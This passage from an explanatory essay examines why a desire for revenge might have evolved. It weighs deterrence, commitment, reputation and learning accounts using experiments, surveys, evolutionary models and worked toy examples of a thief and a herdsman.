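Onlookers have even more to work out. They need to know about the original theft, or the retaliation will look like an unprovoked attack, and they must judge whether what they are planning to do resembles that theft.

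Some experiments suggest that people learn in this way. Linda Molm (1997) analysed five laboratory studies in which pairs of people negotiated over 250 rounds and could reward or punish each other. Partners who punished in response to bad treatment tended to reward each other more often, while those who punished regardless of what the other had done tended to reward each other less. The finding is a correlation, but it fits the idea that punishment works by teaching people what will provoke it.

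The threat of retaliation can also deter harm before anyone carries it out. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. People offer about 28 percent on average. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, leaving both with nothing, and the average offer rises to about 40 percent. In an experiment by Diamond (1977), a supposed evaluator harshly criticised essays by male students. A day later, the students could give him what they thought were electric shocks. Those who expected to change places with him afterwards chose weaker shocks. Because the students were themselves taking revenge, the experiment also shows that fear of counter-revenge can restrain an avenger.

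If retaliation deters by teaching, an avenger has reason to make clear which act he is punishing. Petersen, Sell and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Criminal Justice*, propose that punitive feelings motivate people to make the wrongdoer suffer and to let him know which act the suffering repays. Many participants in the experiments on secret and explained punishments wanted something similar. An avenger who did both would teach the wrongdoer which act to avoid, even if he had no interest in changing the wrongdoer's future behaviour.

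### How much one person's welfare counts for another

McCullough and colleagues describe the effect of revenge in terms of a welfare tradeoff ratio, which measures how much weight someone gives to another person's welfare compared with his own. They think the mind stores a separate ratio for each person we deal with. If the ratio is w, he will take a benefit b that causes the other person a loss c when b is at least w × c. Someone with a ratio of 1 gives the other's losses the same weight as his own. With a ratio of 1/2, he would cause a loss of up to 2 to gain 1. At zero he would do any amount of damage for the smallest benefit, and with a negative ratio, as people may have towards enemies, he would accept a loss himself to harm the other person.

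On this theory, people resent an injury largely because it reveals how little weight the wrongdoer gives to their welfare relative to his own. A deliberate act that does great damage for a trivial gain shows that the wrongdoer hardly cares about the victim, while an accident that does the same damage does not. How much weight people expect also depends on the relationship. Parents put up with broken sleep and tantrums because they never expected a small child to give much weight to their convenience.

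A person can have two ratios towards the same individual. The monitored ratio governs what he does when the other may find out and respond, and the intrinsic ratio governs what he does when the other will never know. An employee who flatters a feared colleague at work and insults him in private has a high monitored ratio and a low intrinsic one. Revenge mainly raises the monitored ratio. It can deter a thief without making him fond of his neighbour, provided that when the neighbour might catch him, he acts as if each unit of the neighbour's loss mattered more than two units of his own gain. This restates the earlier condition, because the expected retaliation, 3p, exceeds 2 when p is above 2/3.

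If revenge works by deterring harm, it should stop working when nobody is watching. In experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, players who could fine one another contributed more to a common fund, and contributions fell quickly once the experimenters removed the fines.

The theory of ratios and the deterrence sum can give different results. In the invented example, the thief gains 2 and the neighbour loses 1, so even a thief who valued the neighbour's welfare equally with his own would take the goods. Petersen and colleagues say that people are less likely to see an act as exploitation when someone in their cooperative circle gains a lot and the other person loses little. They cite a study by Rossi, Simpson and Miller (1985) in which people judged theft more mildly when the thief was feeding his family. But a hungry thief may come back more often than a greedy one, and ten thefts do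 the victim the same harm whatever the reason for them. A victim who resents the hungry thief less is responding to how much the thief values his welfare, which is only a rough guide to how much revenge would reduce future theft.

### When the relationship is worth keeping

The person who injures us is often a brother, a friend or someone whose help we need at harvest. Revenge takes effort and may provoke counter-revenge, and in these cases it may also end a valuable relationship. Suppose the thief is also a friend whose future help is worth 8 to the neighbour, and revenge has an even chance of ending the friendship. This adds an expected loss of 4 to the original loss of 3, for a total of 7, so revenge is now worthwhile only if its chance of stopping ten thefts is above 0.7. If the thief has apologised and is unlikely to steal more than a few more times, revenge can't be worthwhile.

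McCullough and colleagues therefore propose a second mental system, which holds back revenge when the relationship is worth more than the deterrence. It also makes the victim behave in ways that may restore the relationship, for instance by reminding the offender of past kindnesses. Such gestures are meant to raise the offender's intrinsic ratio, so that he treats the victim better even when the victim isn't watching. *To Blame or to Forgive?*, a paper on criminal justice, similarly describes vengeance and forgiveness as responses to exploitation that reduce the risk of more. Vengeance penalizes exploitation, and forgiveness makes the relationship seem more valuable to the exploiter.

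Some victims don't retaliate even though they haven't forgiven the offender. A servant may put up with a master's cruelty because he is too weak to do anything else, and someone with little to gain from a relationship may leave it. McCullough and colleagues expect victims to forgive mainly when the relationship has future value and the offender seems unlikely to repeat the harm.

People do seem to respond to both the value of the relationship and the risk of being harmed again. In a study that followed people for 100 days after someone had hurt them, those who saw more value in the relationship forgave faster, even after the researchers accounted for how painful the offence had been, how close the victim felt to the offender and whether the offender had apologised. Apologies help, but an admission of guilt without remorse or compensation can make people less forgiving. This makes sense if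 victims are estimating what the offender will do next, because the admission confirms that he acted deliberately and gives no sign that he will change.

Studies of forgiveness usually only measure how much people value a relationship, but Marina Cords and Sylvie Thurnheer (1993) changed that value in long-tailed macaques. They used food to start fights between pairs of monkeys and recorded how often each pair made up. Then they installed a popcorn dispenser that worked only if the monkeys cooperated, and reconciliation after fights became about three times as common. This is good evidence that a partner's value affects what happens after a fight. It is less clear that the monkeys were repairing a damaged relationship. The primatologist Joan Silk has argued that friendly contact may only signal that the fight is over.

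### A retributive desire governed by cues

The avenger does not have to make any of these calculations consciously. Natural selection can instead tie the strength of the urge to retaliate to calibrating cues, which are features of the situation that in the past indicated whether retaliation would bring a net benefit.

The way people recognise siblings is a good model. Petersen and colleagues describe research suggesting that the mind estimates kinship from two cues: seeing one's mother care for a younger child as a baby, and living with another child for many years while growing up. A higher estimate makes people more willing to help a sibling and more disgusted by the thought of sex with them. A man who feels this disgust is not trying to avoid inbreeding, since he may never have heard of its dangers and would feel the same about an adopted sister who grew up with him. His disgust is about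 her, but its strength depends on cues that once indicated genetic relatedness.

Cosmides and Tooby (2006), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Moral Heuristics, and the Law*, argue that many moral intuitions evolved for particular types of situation that people met in small ancestral bands, and that the cues that marked those situations still trigger the intuitions today. If revenge works this way, its motive can be entirely retributive in content while its triggers and strength follow cues that once predicted deterrent value. The avenger wants the wrongdoer to suffer for what he did, and how strongly he wants this depends on whether the act was deliberate, whether the wrongdoer is sorry, how useful the wrongdoer is as a friend and how dangerous he is as an enemy.

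Imagine that two herders, Anna and Boris, each have a goat deliberately stolen by a stranger. Both want the thief to suffer for it, and neither thinks about future thefts. Anna's desire would be weak if the harm were an accident, would fade if the thief returned the goat and was plainly ashamed, and would hardly arise against a cousin who guards her flock in winter. Boris wants everyone who has harmed him to suffer, just as strongly whoever they are and whatever they do afterwards.

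Suppose Anna and Boris each suffer ten injuries in a lifetime. In three cases, revenge would certainly prevent ten further thefts, for a net gain of 7 each time. In the other seven, it would prevent nothing, for a loss of 3 each time. If Anna is angry enough to take revenge in only the first three cases, she gains 21. Boris takes revenge all ten times, so he gains 21 and loses 21, for no net gain. Anna's anger doesn't have to be very accurate, because she would still be 18 ahead after one pointless act of revenge. Over many generations, Anna's kind of desire would replace Boris's.

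If an interviewer asked Anna and Boris about the stranger, both would truthfully say that he deserved to suffer, so their answers wouldn't show how they differ. Anna has no hidden plan to deter, and she holds back from her cousin because she is less angry with him, not because she has worked out the value of his help. To see the difference, the interviewer would have to compare when and how much each of them wanted revenge across many injuries.

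McCullough and colleagues describe the system largely in terms of computation, but it may work mostly through emotions. In a comment published with their paper, Filippo Aureli and Colleen Schaffner argue that people and monkeys can rely on feelings built up by past dealings with an individual, without computing the future value of the relationship. This would be another way for cues to govern a desire, and would suit animals that retaliate but surely do not forecast.

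A desire triggered by cues will sometimes arise when it can't serve its function. In *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) compare the desire to punish with sexual attraction. A man can be attracted to a woman he knows is on the contraceptive pill, because attraction responds to her appearance, not to what he knows about her fertility. Similarly, people may punish strangers in anonymous one-off games because their ancestors could rarely be sure they would never see someone again.

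### Intent, future conduct and rehabilitation

Intent is an obvious candidate for a calibrating cue, because deliberate harm, unlike accidental harm, shows how little the offender cares about the victim. Petersen and colleagues cite research from several cultures in which people thought punishment more appropriate, and making amends less appropriate, the more intentional an offence was. *Why Motive Matters* extends the argument to an offender's motive, as another clue to how much he values other people's welfare. But intent also affects what an offender deserves, so Carlsmith and colleagues used it as a sign of retribution. Evidence that people punish deliberate harm more severely is therefore consistent with the deterrence hypothesis but doesn't favour it over a simple concern with desert.

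In *To punish or repair?*, Petersen, Sell and colleagues (2012) looked for a case where concern for what an offender deserves and concern for his future behaviour would lead to different responses. They proposed that people make two separate judgements about an offender. People judge how serious the crime was, which determines how strongly they want to react. They also judge the offender's association value, meaning the expected benefit of continuing to deal with him, which determines whether they want to punish him or repair the relationship. If people cared only about what the offender deserved, his likely future behaviour should not affect this choice.

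In a paper questionnaire, 4,116 Danish upper-secondary students aged 15 to 21 read about a robbery with assault, an act of vandalism and a rape. For each crime, they rated how serious it was and how likely the offender was to do something similar again. They also said whether they preferred rehabilitation or punishment and how intense the response should be. A low chance of reoffending counted as high association value. The table shows how far the students' preferences shifted, on a scale from 0 to 1, as either seriousness or association value went from its lowest to its highest value while the other stayed the same.

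| Crime | Effect of association value on preference for rehabilitation | Effect of seriousness on preference for rehabilitation | Effect of association value on intensity | Effect of seriousness on intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 0.38 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.19 | 0.39 |
| Vandalism | 0.27 | −0.14 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Rape | 0.29 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 | 0.54 |

Students were much more willing to rehabilitate an offender they thought unlikely to reoffend. The seriousness of the crime had little influence on that choice, but it mattered more for the intensity of the response. This may explain why earlier researchers, including Carlsmith and colleagues, found so little concern for the future. They mostly asked how severe a punishment should be, and seldom asked whether people wanted to punish at all.

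Two of the stories also included an experiment. Some students read that the vandal had committed three similar crimes, and others read that he had no record. Their average rating of his association value was 0.23 with the record and 0.81 without it, but the record barely changed how serious they thought the crime was. In the rape story, the offender was either a young man from an immigrant background or a conscript. Students who were very hostile to immigrants thought the conscript was less likely to reoffend than the man from an immigrant background, by 0.14 on the scale, while the least hostile students saw almost no difference. Neither group thought the rape was more serious when the offender had an immigrant background. A cue of this kind can therefore make people harsher towards outsiders even when they agree about how serious the crime is.

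The researchers ran a second study in the United States, where support for punishment is much stronger than in Denmark. They used a case of battery and measured association value by asking whether the offender would become a productive member of society. They concluded that the theory held in both countries.

These studies show that people consider the future as well as the past when they choose a kind of response, but they don't show that an evolved cue is responsible. A student who consciously reasons that rehabilitation is wasted on a hardened vandal would give the same answers. The students also judged strangers, as citizens, and had no relationship with the offender to lose.

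### Expecting to be next

Krasnow and colleagues asked why people punish on behalf of strangers. They hypothesised that witnesses treat someone's behaviour towards others as a cue to how that person will treat them. The rival social-benefits hypothesis is that such punishment evolved to keep groups cooperative, in which case it should not matter whether the victim is the punisher or someone else.

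In the first experiment, 120 people in California, mostly students, played in anonymous groups of three. One player, the dictator, divided $10 between himself and a recipient. A third player, the punisher, had $5 and could spend it to reduce the dictator's share by 20 percent per dollar. Everyone chose as both dictator and punisher before learning which role would count.

The dictators also made a series of choices between money for themselves and $20 for one of the others, such as keeping $10 or giving the recipient $20. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much each dictator valued the recipient and the punisher. The punishers guessed what the dictator had chosen and earned 25 cents for every correct guess.

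Dictators who gave less to the recipient also valued the punisher less (a correlation of 0.43), even though they had never dealt with the punisher. Punishers expected this, guessing that the dictator valued them about as much as he valued the recipient. Those who thought he valued them less spent more on punishing him, and when he gave nothing, 55 percent of punishers paid to punish him. Because the two guesses were so similar, the experiment could not show which one motivated the punishment.

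The second experiment separated them. Krasnow and colleagues recruited 400 Americans online and put them in groups of one dictator and three punishers. The dictator divided a dollar with each punisher separately, giving either 10 or 50 cents, and each punisher had another 50 cents to spend on punishment. The three punishers received different information:

- One learned only how the dictator had treated another person. These punishers spent about 5 cents more, on average, when he had treated that person badly.
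- Another learned how he had treated two other people. Bad treatment of either one increased punishment by roughly the same amount.
- The last learned how the dictator had treated another person and how he had treated the punisher. Here the punisher's own treatment had an effect about seven times as large as the other person's, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

When punishers knew how the dictator had treated them, they largely stopped responding to how he had treated the stranger. Across all three conditions, people punished more when they believed the dictator placed little value on them, and their beliefs about how he valued the other person made no further difference. This fits the idea that the stranger's treatment mattered mainly as a warning of how the dictator might treat them, and is hard to explain if punishers cared equally about every breach of fairness.

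The result is better evidence for self-protection than for deterrence in particular. A punisher who received 10 cents also had much less than the dictator and might have punished to narrow the gap. Crockett and colleagues controlled for this in Zurich by letting a computer make some of the unfair choices, but the American experiment did not. It also did not vary whether the punisher would meet the dictator again.

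### What would count against the hypothesis

We can't observe natural selection shaping our ancestors' desire for revenge, so the case for its function has to rest largely on how well its design fits that function. If the desire evolved to deter harm, it should vary with the factors that affected how well retaliation deterred. One match between the desire and these factors is weak evidence, but several matches that other explanations don't predict are much stronger evidence, just as a notched piece of metal is probably a key if every notch fits the same lock.

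The hypothesis would have been damaged if people had been as vengeful about accidents as about deliberate harm, or more vengeful towards friends they needed than towards strangers who were no use to them. Petersen and colleagues accept that it would count against their theory if expectations about an offender's future didn't affect the kind of response people wanted, but they already knew from survey results Petersen reported in 2007 that these expectations did matter. Krasnow and colleagues would have had to give up their account if witnesses had kept punishing for the stranger's sake after learning that the dictator had treated the witnesses themselves well.

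Other findings already fit poorly with the idea that the desire for revenge evolved to deter harm. Wrongs that are hard to detect need harsher retaliation to deter them, so a system that evolved for deterrence might make people want to punish such wrongs more. Yet in the Princeton experiments and the study of punitive damages in Phoenix, the chance of detection made no difference to how much people wanted to punish. Defenders of the idea could answer that harsher revenge would also have provoked more counter-revenge, or that our ancestors could seldom reliably estimate the chance of detection. Both answers are plausible, but neither is based on evidence.

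Secret punishment raises a similar difficulty. A wrongdoer who doesn't know that he has suffered retaliation cannot learn from it, yet the men in Zurich paid to punish secretly. McCullough and colleagues can reply that evolved systems misfire in unfamiliar conditions. This is a good answer for anonymous games between strangers, but it is less convincing for secrecy in general, because people in any society can damage an enemy's property at night.

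The reply is also too easy if it excuses every failure. A fairer test would use situations that our ancestors must have met many times, such as having an enemy who has become too old or too badly injured to hurt anyone. McCullough and colleagues predict that revenge should lose some of its appeal when the offender can do no more harm, unless taking revenge would warn others. If victims in small communities wanted revenge on a harmless enemy as much as on a dangerous one, even when nobody else would hear of it, their desire would look more like Boris's than Anna's.

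## Why selection would favour a wish for revenge over a plan to deter

If revenge evolved because it deterred aggressors, it seems odd that avengers don't simply aim at deterrence. A creature that did would retaliate when this was likely to prevent enough harm, and not otherwise. It would never pay to fine a stranger in secret, and it wouldn't punish a murderer who was already dying of a fever. People do such things, or want to, because they want the wrongdoer to suffer for what he did.

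Natural selection might have favoured a wish for revenge over a plan to deter for three main reasons. The wish can make a threat believable where a plan cannot. It can also keep a victim from learning to give in to a persistent aggressor. And it takes less foresight than working out whether an offender's suffering will prevent anything. All three explanations could be true, but they apply in different circumstances.

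### A threat that a planner can't make

Suppose a thief and a herdsman meet alone and will never meet again. The thief can take goods that each of them values at 2 (all numbers here are invented). If he does, the herdsman can retaliate, at a loss of 1 to himself and 4 to the thief.

| What happens | Thief | Herdsman |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft without retaliation | +2 | −2 |
| Theft with retaliation | −2 | −3 |

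A herdsman who only wants to limit his losses will not retaliate, because once the goods are gone he loses 2 if he does nothing and 3 if he retaliates. He can threaten to retaliate, but a thief who understands him will ignore the threat. If the herdsman wants revenge badly enough to accept the extra loss, and the thief knows it, theft would leave the thief 2 worse off, so he goes away and the herdsman keeps his goods without a fight.

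Someone who plans to deter theft needs the thief to fear retaliation beforehand. But once the theft has happened, the plan has failed and gives him no reason to lose more by retaliating. A grievance over the theft gives him a reason to retaliate even then.

Repeated meetings only partly solve the planner's problem. If he and the thief both know that they will meet exactly ten times, retaliation after the tenth theft deters nothing, so the thief can safely steal then. Because the thief will steal at the tenth meeting anyway, retaliation after the ninth theft deters nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. Real people rarely reason that far back or know which meeting will be the last. But a planner's threats, unlike a vengeful man's, still weaken as a relationship nears its end.

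The general idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling in 1960. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, explains it with several of Schelling's examples. When two teenagers drive at each other to see who will swerve first, one can win by visibly throwing away his steering wheel. A man who would pay $20,000 for a car can bet a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000, and the dealer then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The missing steering wheel and the bet are commitment devices, which bind someone to a threat he would otherwise have no reason to carry out.

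In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the country, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not announced it yet. A herdsman whose wish for revenge is secret has the same problem. The thief robs him anyway, and the herdsman retaliates and ends up with −3, the worst result in the table.

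The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in a 1988 book, applied this reasoning to emotions. *Normative Feeling* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2025) summarises Frank's argument that someone prone to outrage when cheated is committed to punishing the cheater even at a material loss.

Aggressors can commit themselves too. Pinker describes protesters who lie down on a railway line because they know the driver will stop, and a company that responds by making the driver unable to stop. In the invented game, if a thief will steal regardless of the consequences, a vengeful herdsman ends up with −3 and a calculating one with −2, so vengefulness is an advantage only against people who can still change their minds.

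### Avengers and bluffers

Thieves can't see what a herdsman wants. Suppose they recognise a vengeful herdsman with probability r, and rob him when they fail to recognise him. He then loses 3(1 − r) on average, while a calculating herdsman loses 2 every time. The vengeful herdsman does better if 3(1 − r) is less than 2, which means r is above 1/3.

This assumes that thieves never mistake a calculating herdsman for a vengeful one. If they make that mistake with probability f, the calculating herdsman loses only 2(1 − f) on average, and r has to be above (1 + 2f)/3. For example, if f is 1/4, r must be above 1/2. If calculating herdsmen bluff so well that they look exactly like vengeful ones, r and f are equal and the vengeful herdsmen always do worse, because thieves rob both equally often and only the vengeful herdsmen also suffer the losses of a fight.

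Bluffing should therefore spread, which is the most serious objection to the commitment argument. Friedman and Singh (2003) call this the Viceroy problem in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*. Monarch butterflies feed on toxic milkweed, and birds learn to avoid their bright markings. In Friedman and Singh's account, the viceroy butterfly has evolved almost identical markings and gets the same protection without eating poison.

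A bluff works less well as it becomes more common. If every herdsman scowls, a thief learns nothing from a scowl, and he benefits from robbing scowling men unless at least half of them are avengers. Similarly, once there are many viceroys, a hungry bird benefits from trying a few butterflies and spitting out the bad ones. This limits the number of bluffers, but it also harms the avengers, because thieves now test them.

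One answer is that people are good at spotting fakes. Pinker reports a proposal by the biologist Robert Trivers that once moral emotions had evolved, people gained from imitating them, and others then gained from telling real emotions from sham ones. Someone who makes amends in a calculating way, for instance, arouses suspicion. If real anger is easier to display convincingly than pretended anger, selection would favour real anger over a planner's imitation. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace how this theory grew out of the study of credible threats and promises, and note that psychologists are now testing it in experiments. The argument requires both that people take a scowling man's threats more seriously and that people who would not carry out the threat find the scowl hard to produce.

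Reputation is another answer to the problem of recognition. People who live together for years don't have to read each other's faces. Friedman and Singh point out that mistakes and misfortunes keep giving people occasions for revenge, so a small group soon finds out who takes it. But this weakens the case for a wish for revenge over a plan to deter, because a calculating man can also see that a reputation for revenge is worth having and retaliate to earn it. The vengeful man keeps an advantage mainly where no one else will find out what he did, or where he has little time left to benefit from a reputation.

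Reputation also works less well with strangers, who may know which village someone comes from but nothing else about him. Each villager then benefits from the village's fierce reputation and would like to leave the fighting to others. Friedman and Singh suggest that groups deal with this by lowering the status of members who are less vengeful than expected, who then lose their first pick of land or marriage partners. In one of their examples, the group's norm is a vengefulness of 3 and people settle at about 2. They also think people can adjust to a new norm within months, citing media stories about children from Belfast and Beirut who adapted quickly to life in the United States and readapted when they went home. These stories are weak evidence, but if they are accurate, people learn much of their vengefulness from their group.

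Another question is how vengefulness could have started. In the invented game, the herdsman loses a quarter of whatever harm he does to the thief. If he is slightly vengeful and inflicts a harm of 1, he loses 0.25, and the thief still comes out 1 ahead and keeps stealing. Only a harm of more than 2 deters the thief. A little vengefulness is therefore worse than none, but evolution usually proceeds by small steps. Friedman and Singh call this the threshold problem.

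One argument is that even slight vengefulness can deter cheating in repeated dealings, because people who need each other already have some reason to behave well. In the model behind this argument, δ is the weight someone gives to future dealings, from 0 for none to almost 1. A person will resist cheating a partner who isn't vengeful at all only if δ is above 1/2. If the partner has half the vengefulness needed to deter a stranger, δ only needs to be above 1/3. Each small increase in vengefulness thus deters a few more people. Gossip helps too, since telling the neighbours about a cheat is much easier than fighting him.

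### When nobody can see who is vengeful

Economists have studied the same problem with models in which preferences evolve, a method Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Preferences determine how people behave, behaviour determines their fitness, and fitness determines which preferences become more common. In these models, people can gain from wanting something other than their own material advantage, because this changes how others behave. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that selection favours some departure from material self-interest in almost every game.

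The results depend heavily on whether people can observe each other's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) were among several economists who showed that if nobody can, and people meet at random in one large population, evolution tends to produce behaviour that looks purely self-interested. In the example of the thief and the herdsman, thieves who can't tell herdsmen apart steal as long as fewer than half of herdsmen are vengeful. The vengeful ones then lose 3 and the others 2, so vengefulness declines. If more than half are vengeful, nobody steals and both kinds do equally well. But the vengeful still lose more from an occasional reckless theft, so their share slowly drops below half and then falls quickly.

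Herold (2010), in *Carrot or Stick*, gets a different result by placing people in small groups. He calls his model a haystack model, after the biologist John Maynard Smith's example of mice that spend the summer in separate haystacks and mix at harvest time. Chance decides who joins which group, and nobody can identify the vengeful members. Aggressors only have to learn how often people in their own group retaliate. Periodically, people reproduce according to how well they have done, and new groups form.

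To apply this to the invented game, suppose that each group has three herdsmen. Thieves stop stealing if two or more of them are vengeful, because theft is then worth at most 2 − 4 × 2/3, which is negative. Whether an individual herdsman gains from being vengeful depends on the other two:

- If neither of them is vengeful, thieves steal anyway, and his vengefulness costs him an extra 1.
- If exactly one is, his vengefulness makes the thieves stop, which saves him 2.
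- If both are, thieves stay away whatever he is like.

When a share g of the whole population is vengeful, a vengeful herdsman's average advantage is 2 × 2g(1 − g) − (1 − g)². This is positive if g is above 1/5. Above that threshold vengefulness spreads until everyone has it, and below it vengefulness dies out. If each group has five herdsmen, the threshold rises to 1/3. Vengeful herdsmen never do better than others in their own group, but they gain overall because they are more likely to live in groups that thieves leave alone.

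Vengefulness still has to spread from almost no one to a fifth of the population. Herold suggests that people who reward good behaviour make this possible. Because rewarders give something up only when their rewards work, and avengers only when their threats fail, a few rewarders can spread where a few avengers can't. In the same example, if a rewarder gives up 1 to give 4 to a thief who leaves him alone, rewarders settle at two thirds of the population. Many groups are then so close to being safe from theft that one avenger is enough to make them safe, and avengers can spread. Herold finds that avengers replace everyone else under some further conditions, including that punishing takes little from the punisher.

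The model doesn't fit people perfectly. It predicts that eventually either everyone or no one will be willing to punish, but people vary widely in how vengeful they are. It also assumes that groups break up quickly relative to the pace of evolution. Still, it shows that vengefulness can survive without any visible sign of it, as long as aggressors stay in one place long enough to learn what its inhabitants are like.

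### Thieves who learn and victims who don't

So far the herdsman's character has been fixed. Real victims learn from experience, which can teach them to submit. This is another reason why selection would favour a wish for revenge.

In *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014) simulated agents that could steal and punish thieves. The agents used Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates the value of each action in each situation, adjusts the estimate after seeing what the action brings, and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. The agents reproduced according to the objective rewards they collected, but they learned from subjective rewards, which could evolve. An agent could therefore inherit something like a taste for punishing, which changed what it learned without directly helping it to reproduce.

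The agents typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves that was too strong for experience to remove. They also evolved only a weak bias against stealing, so an agent that met a victim who didn't punish soon learned to steal from it.

The invented game helps to explain this pattern if the same thief and herdsman meet many times. After each theft, the herdsman immediately loses 1 more if he retaliates and nothing more if he lets the matter go. Any benefit from retaliating comes later, when the thief holds back, and the herdsman has to connect this with a fight that may have happened weeks before. The thief gets much clearer feedback, since each theft immediately leaves him 2 better or worse off. If both begin by trying all their options, the herdsman is likely to give up retaliating before the thief gives up stealing. Once the herdsman retaliates less than half the time, the thief gains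 on average from stealing and learns that he does.

Suppose that the herdsman inherits a satisfaction in retaliating that feels like a gain of 0.5. Retaliation still feels like a loss of 0.5 overall, so he still gives in, but more slowly. If the satisfaction feels like a gain of more than 1, each act of retaliation makes him more likely to retaliate again, and the thief can't train him to stop. But a thief who inherits a reluctance to steal that feels like a loss of 0.5 still feels 1.5 better off after robbing someone who doesn't resist, so he can leave resolute herdsmen alone and rob the others.

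If the two meet 20 times and the thief gives up after three fights, a resolute herdsman loses 9 in total, while one who never retaliates loses 40. The commitment argument requires the thief to recognise the herdsman as resolute in advance, but here the thief can find out by robbing him. The herdsman does need to meet the same thief again, or other thieves who have heard about the fights.

Resolution can also be a mistake, because the thief may never learn. The resolute herdsman then fights 20 times and loses 60, instead of the 40 he would lose by giving in. If some thieves stop after three fights and the rest never do, resolution is better on average as long as fewer than about 61 percent are unteachable. When victims can learn, a thief gains by being stubborn, because they will eventually stop fighting back. Two arrangements can therefore sustain themselves, one in which victims are rigid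 and thieves adapt to them, and another in which thieves are rigid and victims submit.

*Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) analysed this conflict with evolutionary models, learning simulations and an experiment on people. A player is flexible if experience changes his behaviour and rigid if it doesn't. Flexibility helps both the thief and the victim because they meet different kinds of opponent. But in a competitive game it can also lead a learner into behaviour that consistently serves him badly. Morris and colleagues found that the balance between these effects depends on how learning proceeds in the game.

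When thieves and victims can both learn from experience, and punishing a thief hurts the victim at once, the victim gives in first. Victims therefore have more to gain from an urge to retaliate whatever the consequences, whereas thieves already do well by learning. This would change if retaliation benefited victims immediately, for example because thieves usually dropped the goods and ran. Victims could then learn from experience to retaliate and would have less need of an inherited urge.

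People in an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues behaved much like the simulated agents, stealing flexibly but punishing stubbornly. This supports the account, though the participants had been dealing with cheats all their lives. They might have learned to be stubborn or absorbed a norm about standing up for oneself, whereas the simulated agents could only have inherited their stubbornness.

The account is also a little hard to reconcile with the finding that students who fined a cheat felt worse afterwards. If people learned from how revenge felt, some should have stopped wanting it. The urge may depend more on the satisfaction people expect than on what they get.

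### Saving on foresight

The remaining explanation is that a plan to deter is hard to carry out well. A planner has to estimate how many more thefts he faces, how likely a beating is to prevent them, who else will hear of it, and whether the thief's brothers will retaliate. He also has to do this while angry or frightened. Someone who wants the thief to suffer can skip most of these estimates, because selection favoured that wish in the kinds of situation where acting on it usually left the avenger better off.

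Impatience can also lead a planner to forgo revenge that would benefit him. Suppose that a man would lose 3 today by taking revenge on a thief, but would certainly prevent losses of 10 over the coming years. If he gives future losses only a quarter of the weight of present ones, he values the benefit at 2.5 and does not take revenge. This is a bad choice, even though he forecast the effects correctly. A strong present desire to see the thief suffer would correct for his impatience.

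In *Payback without Bookkeeping*, Wiegman compares the design of retributive motives to the way paper wasps build. The wasps have no inborn blueprint, but they make intricate nests by following a few very simple rules. He notes that many theorists already agree that the urge to retaliate secures benefits that individuals can't reliably anticipate, and he thinks they should explain it with even simpler mechanisms. The system that McCullough and colleagues propose requires victims to distinguish deliberate from accidental harm. Wiegman objects that researchers have found evidence of this ability in only a handful of species besides humans, and that a rat doesn't need it to deter a rival.

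The simulation by Anagnou and colleagues shows that a simple feeling can also restrain those who receive punishment. A hundred agents share a supply of food, and each has a mood that can affect how much it eats. When the agents only compete, they evolve to eat more in a bad mood and eventually exhaust the supply. When they can punish others for taking too much, they evolve to eat less in a bad mood. Their mood works as a rough sign of social disapproval, although no agent predicts punishment for overeating.

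Simple strategies don't always win, however. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes an agent that infers what its partners are thinking. In an evolutionary competition, the agent beat existing fixed-rule strategies and sustained cooperation across a wider range of settings. The competition concerned cooperation, not revenge, but the result makes it harder to assume that selection will always favour the simpler mind.

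The argument from economy also does not explain why the simple motive would be a wish for suffering, since an urge to lash out would be simpler still. Wiegman himself thinks someone can be driven to pay back a wrong without caring about the other person's suffering as such. One possible reply is that a wish can guide behaviour over a long period. An animal with a reflex bites or does nothing, but a man who wants his father's murderer to suffer can wait ten years, learn where the murderer lives and choose when to act. He has to plan how to reach the murderer, but he does not have to foresee what the killing will prevent.

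Humans do have foresight, and the explanations differ most clearly over whether the wish for revenge is useful to someone who has it. If the wish merely saved effort, a person who could forecast perfectly would do at least as well without it. But in the one-off meeting between thief and herdsman, perfect foresight doesn't help the herdsman. He sees that retaliation will gain him nothing, and the thief knows he sees this, so the thief takes his goods.

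### Evidence that would tell them apart

A direct test of the commitment argument would be whether people can recognise an avenger before they wrong him. Researchers could film people in an argument, find out later which of them pay to punish a cheat, and ask strangers to identify those people from the film. Even if the strangers did better than chance, vengefulness might not be an advantage. Using the numbers from the invented game, if strangers correctly picked out 60 percent of the avengers and wrongly picked 30 percent of the others, vengefulness would be an advantage, because r would only have to be above 53 percent. If they wrongly picked 45 percent of the others, r would have to be above 63 percent, and vengefulness would not be an advantage.

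People often hide their plans for revenge until they strike. This fits badly with the idea that vengefulness deters people by being visible, although a secretive avenger can still earn a reputation for taking revenge afterwards.

To test resistance to training, an experimenter could give victims a partner who steals however often they punish him, and compare how long they keep punishing with how long they keep up another action that costs the same and also achieves nothing. If people dropped both equally quickly, their punishing would look like an ordinary habit. If they gave up the neutral action but went on punishing, something would be stopping them from unlearning punishment in particular. Economy alone gives no reason to expect that, since people can unlearn a simple rule when it fails. On the commitment argument, victims should keep punishing even a partner whom they will never meet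 again and who has no friends to warn.

Selection may have favoured a wish for revenge because it takes less foresight than a plan to deter. This argument would gain support if animals with little foresight retaliated in much the same way as people. Evidence from people who can forecast the effects of punishment is harder to interpret. Most of Baron and Ritov's participants disregarded the effects of a penalty even when they knew them, but a motive that evolved for this reason could easily persist in people who no longer need it.

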